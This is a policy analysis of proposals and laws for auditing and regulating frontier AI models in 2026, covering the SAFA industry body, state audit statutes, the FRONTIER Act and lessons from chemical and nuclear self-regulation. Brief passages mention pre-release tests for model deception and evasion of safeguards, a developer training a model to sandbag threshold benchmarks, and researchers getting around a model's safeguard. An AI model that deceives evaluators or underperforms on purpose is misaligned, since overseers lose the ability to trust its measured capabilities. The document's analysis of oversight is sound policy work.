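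The body would first decide which models count as frontier, using thresholds on benchmarks that it would keep up to date. It would call the developer of such a model a "Frontier Lab" and encourage it to publish technical details of its models, secure its systems, vet key employees and put enough money into safety research. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which would spare most start-ups and universities.

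Hassabis suggested that the standards body review frontier models for up to 30 days before release. It would test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields. It might also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and check for good practices such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping the model's reasoning readable by people. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security tests.

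At first all this would be voluntary, so a developer could still release a model after the body had found something alarming in it. Once the assessments had proved effective, Hassabis wanted frontier models to have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the American market. This requirement could apply to foreign and open models too. He expected the change to follow quickly, but he did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or what score a model would need to pass.

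The body would revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, and replace those that had become too easy. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret. Revision and secrecy would help with outdated and leaked tests, but it would still be hard to defend the pass marks on which compulsory approval depends.

The time limit is another weakness. Under this proposal a developer would allow at most 30 days, but even an AAL-1 audit can take a few months. A review before release would also come too late for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

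Hassabis expected developers to want the title of Frontier Lab for its prestige. That seems plausible while membership requires little of them. But once the title brings a compulsory test that could delay a product, a company near the threshold would have a reason to stay below it, or to appear to. It could, for example, train a model to do slightly worse on the benchmarks used to decide who is covered. The body would have to guard against this as well as against cheating on the safety tests.

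The most ambitious part of the proposal, covered in one sentence, is that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the risks became serious enough. This would answer the main objection to one company pausing alone, that its competitors would overtake it. But Hassabis did not say who could order a slowdown or whether a developer could refuse. If it were voluntary, each company would have to trust the others not to continue in secret. Competitors that agree to hold back products may also face antitrust challenges, so government backing could matter even more for a slowdown than for testing.

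| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for nearly every firm that trades for the public | Voluntary at first |
| Who is covered | Brokerages and their staff | Models above benchmark thresholds, and their developers |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry |
| Board | More public governors than industry representatives | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives; no majority specified |
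| Rules | FINRA drafts them and the SEC approves the important ones | The body sets thresholds and tests under federal oversight; no agency named |
| Checks | Examinations of firms and daily monitoring of trading | Tests of models for up to 30 days before release |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | None specified at first; later, a model that fails could not enter the US market |
| Emergency role | Action against individual firms | A coordinated slowdown among developers |

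In its voluntary stage, the proposed body would have federal oversight, as FINRA does, but a developer could refuse to take part and still sell its models. In the compulsory stage, a model would have to pass a test before entering the market, which is closer to how the American government regulates drugs. In this respect the body would be stricter than FINRA, which mostly regulates how brokers behave and does not have to approve everything they sell.

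According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which would have the power to block a model's release from the agency's first day. The two men agreed that rules should cover only a small group of the most powerful models. They disagreed mainly over whether the government should have the final say.

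### From the White House to the companies

Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026, and he described the Trump administration's response as very positive (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella all praised the idea.

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes the proposed body as an independent regulator that would vet models for safety with industry input.

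The Council paper discusses having such a body report to the SEC. This would copy FINRA closely, but the SEC's expertise is in financial markets. To supervise an AI regulator properly, the SEC would have to hire people who could tell whether a biology test was any good, or borrow them from another agency.

The plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg also reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves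 before the government became more involved.

A working group of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already met several times since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Altman said he would welcome federal rules, but that the leading developers had to create a standards body even without government support. On 15 September OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

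### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and later accounts mostly repeat that report. Stan notes that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified the report. OpenAI's statement of 15 September supports the general story but does not settle the name or the role of government.

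Li lists four tasks for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Specifying the commitments could help because companies now interpret their own promises, as Anthropic does when it decides which of its models count as "highly capable". SAFA could define one test for every member.

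Given these tasks, SAFA looks more like a combination of UL Standards & Engagement, which writes standards, and OSHA, which accredits laboratories, than like FINRA. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. Some wanted SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's, though the group had not settled how the two would divide the work.

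According to Stan, nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. If SAFA required members to report serious incidents within a week and one of them took a month, SAFA could publish the fact, and customers or insurers might react. It could expel the company, but the company could go on selling its models. SAFA could impose a fine only if the company had agreed to pay one, perhaps by depositing money that it would lose if it broke a rule. Such a contract could make SAFA fairly strong while it lasted. But the developers would have to accept the terms before they knew which of them the terms would hurt, and unlike brokers, they could decline to renew.

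They would also have to decide whom to include, as the membership rules were still unsettled. 李 reports that the planners did not expect to cover Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments. Those developers might have to follow SAFA's standards later if their models crossed a threshold set by SAFA. The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times. A company outside SAFA would have some reason to worry if its competitors set the threshold. But a body that left out Meta for long could do little about the risk of a less cautious company overtaking the others.

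The working group was also discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. Besides the two former White House officials whom the companies had approached, they included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. The candidates for scientific adviser included Elizabeth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, both of whom worked with Karnofsky on standards in 2023. The companies had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

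Either scientist would have a conflict of interest. METR would be an obvious candidate for accreditation, so Barnes would have to stay out of that decision. Christiano is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which ties him to a likely member of SAFA, and he advises CAISI, the agency SAFA might have to divide its work with.

By early December 2026 the three companies had a working group, a tentative name, a list of possible tasks and some candidates. No charter, staff, membership list or budget had become public. In an article on 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described a FINRA for AI as one of several ideas people had floated. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September to meet regularly to develop standards. Those meetings could widen support for SAFA or lead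 to a competing body.

The planners do not seem to think a voluntary body is enough. On 30 November Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and said developers should have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis, who stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, still supports international standards, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

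### What its founders still have to decide

The Council on Foreign Relations published its article before the White House plan stalled, but most of the questions in it apply equally to a private body. Two of the article's three authors used to be senior AI officials, one at the National Security Agency and the other at NIST.

The paper compares developers that fund their own evaluators with companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's board has a majority of public members, which is one protection against this kind of dependence. But the paper warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board loses sight of public priorities. AI may be especially prone to this because so many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or might want to.

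Their remedy is to separate three activities from the start: writing the specifications for what counts as safe and tested, building the shared testing tools, and running the evaluations. AI companies would fund the shared tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering organisation, but not the specifications. UL divided itself in a similar way in 2022.

This arrangement would be hard to reconcile with SAFA if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic both planned and paid for its standards. The companies could still build the testing tools and leave the specifications to a body funded by donors or a government. Writing standards should cost much less than testing frontier models at scale, so these neutral funders would not have to match the industry's spending.

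The body would have to guard more sensitive secrets than FINRA does. According to the Council proposal, no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, but tests of frontier models soon will. With early access to every developer's models, the body would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If intelligence agencies had too much control over it, it could become their subsidiary without the protections they usually have. If it avoided sensitive subjects, an adversary might discover a dangerous capability first.

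On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, according to Ya Libnan, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. If SAFA's testers found a practical attack of this kind, publishing it could help criminals. Telling only the American government could give its spies an advantage over everyone else who relied on the same encryption. SAFA would need a rule for such cases before its first serious test.

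Without a law, SAFA might achieve most by improving evaluators' access to AI companies. AI evaluators usually have to negotiate access for each new model, whereas FINRA's examiners do not have to negotiate for a brokerage's records. SAFA's members could agree to give every accredited evaluator the same minimum access, including private interviews with staff, so that METR and Apollo would not have to bargain separately with OpenAI over whom they may talk to. Even with this agreement, there would be too few people able to carry out the evaluations.

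A private American body may also struggle to win acceptance abroad. According to the Council's analysis, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will probably resist letting an organisation funded by American industry set international standards. The analysis also casts doubt on whether the public would trust a body that tested only for the dangers that concern companies and security agencies, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Hassabis hoped that an American body would lead to shared international rules, but other governments may not wait for one. Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to form a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI, according to The National.

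Finally, a regulator has to be able to show that someone broke a rule. FINRA can count the trades in a retired customer's account, although it may still have to argue about whether they were justified. An AI regulator often can't agree with a developer on how to measure a model's danger, and any measurement may be out of date after the next change to the model. SAFA's reported tasks partly avoid this difficulty, because it is much easier to show that a company reported an incident late than that its model is too dangerous to release.

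## Which laws and government agreements call for outside auditors?

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under a law signed in July 2026, the largest companies must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California has since passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to use one. New York relies on disclosure. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must let independent evaluators test their models. Six companies accepted the idea of an external auditor in a White House accord that no court can enforce. A federal bill that would require audits has not passed.

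### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 builds on earlier laws in California and New York that made developers publish their safety rules and report serious incidents. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note for the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call its yearly audit requirement a significant step beyond those laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires only *large frontier developers* to hire an outside auditor. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company with less revenue does not need an auditor, even if its model is equally dangerous.

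From 1 January 2028 a large developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, the Act's name for a frontier safety policy. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from models that only its own staff use. It is meant to address catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

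The audits begin on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act, explains any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they saw. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

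The developer mostly writes the standard it is audited against. The Act requires the framework to cover thresholds but does not say where to set them, so the auditor mainly checks whether the company kept its own commitments. Suppose one company promises that outside biologists will test every model before release, but they test only nine of its ten models. Another promises only to consider such tests where appropriate, and runs none. The auditor would have to report a deviation at the first company but might find nothing wrong at the second.

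The attorney general can also seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. The two frameworks are public, so readers can compare them, but the auditor isn't required to say which is better.

A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic published both when it withdrew its promise to pause, so the Act would probably have allowed the change. An auditor could still have checked whether the company kept the promise before withdrawing it.

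The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. These terms are better than those most evaluators have had. But the Act does not mention private interviews with staff or tests of the models, so auditors who wanted either might have to argue for it.

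The developer must give the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the report on request, but only to a redacted version, so they may see no more of it than the public does. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because the Act exempts those in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. The attorney general could presumably demand one in a lawsuit.

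A bad report has no automatic effect, so the developer can keep releasing models. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and only if the company has broken its framework, misled the public about it or failed to get an audit. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *Frontier AI Auditing* put the cost of a moderately thorough audit, AAL-2, at $1 million or more. A company that skipped its first audit might therefore pay no more in penalties than such an audit would have cost, though the bad publicity would probably worry it more.

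The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, endorsed the bill, although Brundage has suggested a stricter rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Illinois will charge large developers for administering the Act but will not use that money to hire auditors.

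The Act also leaves the auditor and the developer to work out how to test a model without either revealing its secrets. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tried one method, using the kind of protected computer that researchers had proposed for this purpose. MINT Lab reports that AVERI tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without seeing its weights, and that Google could not see the test questions. Both sides had to approve the code before the computer would run it.

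The protection was incomplete, because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services verified that the computer was running as agreed. The computing overhead was under 5 per cent, and the legal agreements and code review were a bigger burden. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, so the public learned something about the method from the pilot but nothing about the model's safety. The designers have not yet tried the method on many connected chips, which a much larger model would need.

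### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 California adopted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate auditors rather than developers. An existing state law, SB 53, makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework but does not require an audit.

SB 813 creates a title, *independent verification organisation*, for auditors that the state considers expert in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what an applicant must show. Applicants will propose their own tests, measures and methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, how they handle conflicts of interest, and whether the companies they assess have any control over them. It must also have procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that, for example, misrepresents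 its findings or has poor cybersecurity. Granting and removing the title in this way is close to what ISO/IEC call accreditation.

The text states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations, and its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework. It offers one inducement. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider that the system was audited against a standard identified under the law, though the audit cannot settle the case. This could help a company facing a large claim, although a jury might give little weight to a clean audit if the model had caused a disaster.

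An earlier version of the law went further, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety and allowed organisations to assess models against an "advanced safety standard". The final law includes neither provision. It instead requires the agency to look at standards that others have published and to convene working groups, which will include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency reports the groups' findings to the legislature.

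AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a *covered AI audit* in California, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must tell the agency that runs the register which standards they use and which certifications they hold, but the agency does not have to test their competence before registering them. It must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

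A registered auditor must follow rules on independence. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the matter under audit. Individual auditors may not look for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

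Every report must describe the limits of the audit, including anything in its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. This would help readers more than the Illinois rules do, because readers could see, for instance, that the auditor had asked for the training records and never received them. The public can report misconduct, and the agency may remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem.

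Licensed accountants get easier terms. The law treats them as meeting its independence and reporting requirements if they follow their profession's own rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. A licence to practise accountancy is poor evidence that someone can judge a test of an AI model's biological weapons risk, although accountants have much more auditing experience than anyone in AI safety and their rules also require competence.

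The register may have little effect on frontier AI at first. Auditors must list the California laws under which they work, so an audit done only for Illinois probably would not count. Most of METR's reviews probably would not count either, because they assess how dangerous a company's models are rather than whether it has obeyed the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by MLex (2026), sees the two laws as a first step towards audit requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If California adds an audit requirement, it will already have rules for the auditors.

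### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the RAISE Act's definitions, thresholds and structure, with the audit as one of the main additions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that New York has developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. The RAISE Act does not require a third party to check what they write.

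Most of the Illinois law takes effect on the same day, a year before its audit requirement, according to Wilson Sonsini. During 2027, large developers will have to report on their safety work to both states, but neither will require an audit. If a report is false, officials will have to find out some other way, perhaps from an employee. Illinois protects employees who disclose dangers or violations to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal complaints.

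The European Union has gone further than New York on outside testing. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. According to MINT Lab, AVERI notes that companies that sign the code must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. These evaluators test models, which is a narrower job than auditing the company.

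The code, as published in 2025, makes an exception for a company that searches early for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. There are so few evaluators that a company could search in good faith and still not find one. This shortage weakens the duty, and a scheme to train or accredit more evaluators would help.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing technical standards to support the AI Act. Their work mainly concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. This is much closer to the arrangement for toaster ovens than anything in American AI law. But a standard for recruitment software would be of little use in judging whether a frontier model could help a novice make a weapon.

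### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers regular meetings on standards, internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

The government cannot take a signatory to court for breaking the accord, even if the company never appoints an auditor or ignores the auditor's findings. The accord's main value may be that it commits companies to the principle of an external auditor more than a year before Illinois requires one. Having publicly accepted that principle, companies will also find it harder to argue in Congress that outside audits are unworkable.

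### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor in the House. It went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors' announcement, carried by Capitol Releases, says the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits. They would report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department.

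The bill would also give the federal government an emergency power to restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), violations could cost up to $10 million each per day. A developer could hardly treat that as a cost of doing business, as it might with the Illinois penalties. But this emergency power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on these grounds, so if a court overturned the order, no other agency could step in.

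As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) adds that states would have kept their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for organisations that use AI. The quoted words do not make clear whether the Illinois audit requirement would have counted as new, since the governor signed it into law before the bill was introduced but it does not start until 2028.

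On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, released a revised outline with what she calls "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not yet come out.

Someone would have to decide which law was more protective, and the answer could differ from one duty to the next. The federal bill, as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office in July, is stricter on the theft of a frontier model's weights. It counts any such theft as a critical safety incident, while Illinois counts it only if someone dies or is injured. If the federal bill's audits turned out to be weaker than those in Illinois, a court comparing the laws as a whole might reach a different result from one comparing them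 duty by duty.

Illinois already allows developers to comply with a federal requirement instead of the state's if the state agency finds that the federal audits and incident reports are at least substantially equivalent. A company would then need only one audit.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers under a Republican president. When panelists discussed the bill's prospects at a Washington conference on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, while a technology lobbyist expected some movement but doubted how comprehensive it would be (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). State laws face a threat in the meantime, because Trump signed an order in December 2025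 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court.

Anthropic has also given Congress a draft bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that it appeared to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments while making it extremely hard for the federal government to do so.

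If Calvin is right, a company that had kept its promises to its auditor could still release a dangerous model, and neither level of government could easily stop it. The draft would also be hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's public call in June for the government to have the power to block releases. In a reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. He also pointed out that the company had supported SB 53, and had argued for a stronger version, when AI regulation was very unpopular.

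### Who supplies the standards and the auditors?

Compulsory audits work best when auditors have agreed criteria and someone has checked their competence. For appliances, UL's committees write the criteria and OSHA recognises the laboratories. No American AI law yet combines a compulsory audit with both safeguards. The table compares enacted laws and agreements that companies have signed or can sign.

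| Instrument | Duty to use outsiders | Source of the criteria | Who approves the outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of large developers from 2028 | Mostly each developer's own framework | Nobody; the developer picks one with "demonstrated competence" |
| California SB 813 | None | Methods proposed by the auditor, and existing standards considered by the state | The Government Operations Agency |
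| California AB 1405 | None | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | Nobody; the state registers auditors and can remove them |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluation for signatories, with exceptions | The code, and largely each signatory's own risk levels | The signatory, which must find a qualified evaluator |
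| White House accord | An external auditor, by voluntary promise | Standards the signatories have yet to develop | No named body |

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, such standards govern how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports. They would help an AI auditor keep good records and sample a company's files properly, but they don't specify how many dangerous requests a safeguard may let through. AB 1405 has a similar gap, because it requires auditors to use widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

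The lobbyist on the Washington panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that legislators should first define what an AI audit measures and which standards apply, perhaps drawing on ISO. He has a point, though his members include companies that would rather not be audited. Detailed criteria may take a long time, because developers have little reason to hurry and few people can earn a living as auditors until developers are required to hire them. Making audits compulsory, even with loose criteria, would at least create work for auditors.

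Under the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, the director of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would have licensed and overseen "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI would have overseen AI auditors roughly as OSHA oversees electrical laboratories. Unlike most state agencies, CAISI has technical staff who can recognise a bad evaluation, but it would need many more of them. The body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning might also accredit auditors, if it opens.

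California's criteria for verification organisations are due on the day the Illinois audits begin, and the agency must apply them before any organisation can earn the title. The first Illinois auditors will therefore probably start without a state's approval or a shared set of tests. They will have to decide what counts as substantial compliance, how deeply to look and what to tell the public. Their reports will describe these methods, and later auditors and legislators may well copy them, as legislators copied the companies' safety policies. If the first report is undemanding, the standard could be hard to raise once several companies have passed by it.

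## Who should set the norms: the industry, an independent non-profit or a government agency?

Only a government agency can stop an uncooperative company from releasing a dangerous model. An industry body can more easily hire people who understand the model, while a non-profit that takes no money from developers has the least reason to favour them. The chemical and nuclear industries have both tried to police themselves, and their very different results suggest that an industry body needs inspections and penalties backed by outsiders. Mixed designs therefore look more promising than any of the three alone.

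The table compares the three designs on the assumption that each works alone.

| | Industry body | Independent non-profit | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strongest, since members can lend staff | Good, but few people | Limited by government pay |
| Speed | Quick if members agree | Quick to write rules, slow to get them adopted | Slow to set up, but can act overnight once it has the power |
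| Independence from developers | Weakest | Strongest, if others pay | Fairly strong, but exposed to lobbying and politics |
| Power to compel | Contracts and expulsion | Publicity | Law |
| Reach abroad | Members' models wherever they sell them | Any country that adopts its standards | Foreign models sold in its home market |

### The case for each

The companies' best argument for an industry body is that they employ the experts. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and argues that Congress will not let civil servants earn that much. He says Congress could in theory give an agency flexible pay, industry funding and faster procedures, but in practice gives these advantages only to self-regulatory organisations. This is a little overstated, since the federal agency that supervises national banks is funded by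 bank fees and has its own pay scale, though it pays far less than $1 million.

Thomas also expects insiders to write rules faster than officials. But he acknowledges that an industry body would serve its members best by writing one acceptable set of rules and then stopping. He therefore proposes a government supervisor that could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's response is inadequate. So his argument about speed doesn't support the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are reportedly planning, which would have no supervisor.

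*Governing AI Without Agencies* makes a more resigned argument. It predicts that self-regulation will be one of the main ways the United States governs AI in the near term, because the courts have constrained federal agencies, presidents keep changing policy and state laws are a patchwork. This forecast may be right, but it doesn't show that self-regulation will work.

Supporters of independent bodies point to the long record of private technical standards. Mueller (2026) argues that such standards do better than traditional regulation on expertise, adaptability and global reach, and that careful design and government support can manage their weaknesses, such as industry capture and a lack of binding force. Fathom, which promotes private governance of AI, gives the example of American railway companies in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*. The companies agreed among themselves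 on time zones, track gauges and signalling.

The railway example supports some standards more than others. A railway with its own gauge can't exchange trains with its neighbours, so it has a strong reason to follow the common one. But a developer that skips an expensive safety test may gain by getting to market first. A private body could probably get everyone to use the same format for incident reports, because nobody gains by using a different one, but it would have much more trouble getting everyone to delay a profitable model.

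A non-profit can offer a judgement that people have reason to believe. METR could say, without losing a fee, that Anthropic's argument about automated research was inadequate, but it could not make Anthropic do anything about it.

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, makes the strongest case for an agency, which would regulate his own company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he writes that Anthropic had previously asked mostly for transparency laws, because rules written before the risks were clear could have created useless work and missed the real dangers. By the time of the essay, he thought the risks were clear, above all because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. He models the agency on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

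Under his proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would have to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. It could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would have to include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

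Amodei also gives a good reason not to put detailed tests into law. He writes that when Anthropic sets itself a fixed list of safety requirements, those that matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A law is much harder to change than a company's voluntary policy, so the agency would need the power to replace its own tests without going back to Congress.

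The government has already shown that it can act quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls within days of their launch, after researchers at Amazon got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight. According to TechCentral, Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol, and it maintained that less capable rival models could do the same things. An agency with published tests and a right of appeal would at least have had to explain the decision. But the Commerce Department would keep its power to impose export controls, so a company that passed the agency's tests could still be forced to disable its model.

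A government agency's main weakness is its lack of expertise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, writes that existing government systems are not suited to detecting these risks or judging developers' safeguards (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). CAISI is the obvious place to build that ability, and OpenAI wants it strengthened so that it can develop technical expertise, evaluate frontier systems and support independent assessors. But OpenAI's statement doesn't mention any power to block a model, so the CAISI it describes is closer to a government laboratory than to the FAA.

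### Two industries that policed themselves

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. At first, nobody from outside checked whether they complied, and members that ignored the codes faced no real penalty.

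King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. A plausible explanation is that membership improved firms' reputations without requiring them to pollute less, which would appeal most to firms with bad reputations.

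The firms that joined Responsible Care may have been slower to improve anyway, so the comparison doesn't prove that the programme made things worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across their sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so members lost roughly four years of progress. The association began requiring outside certification only after the period that both studies cover.

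The nuclear industry did much better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team that includes experts from other companies inspects and grades each plant. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO's president showed these grades to the assembled chief executives once a year, company by company, which embarrassed the worst performers in front of their peers. The industry's insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

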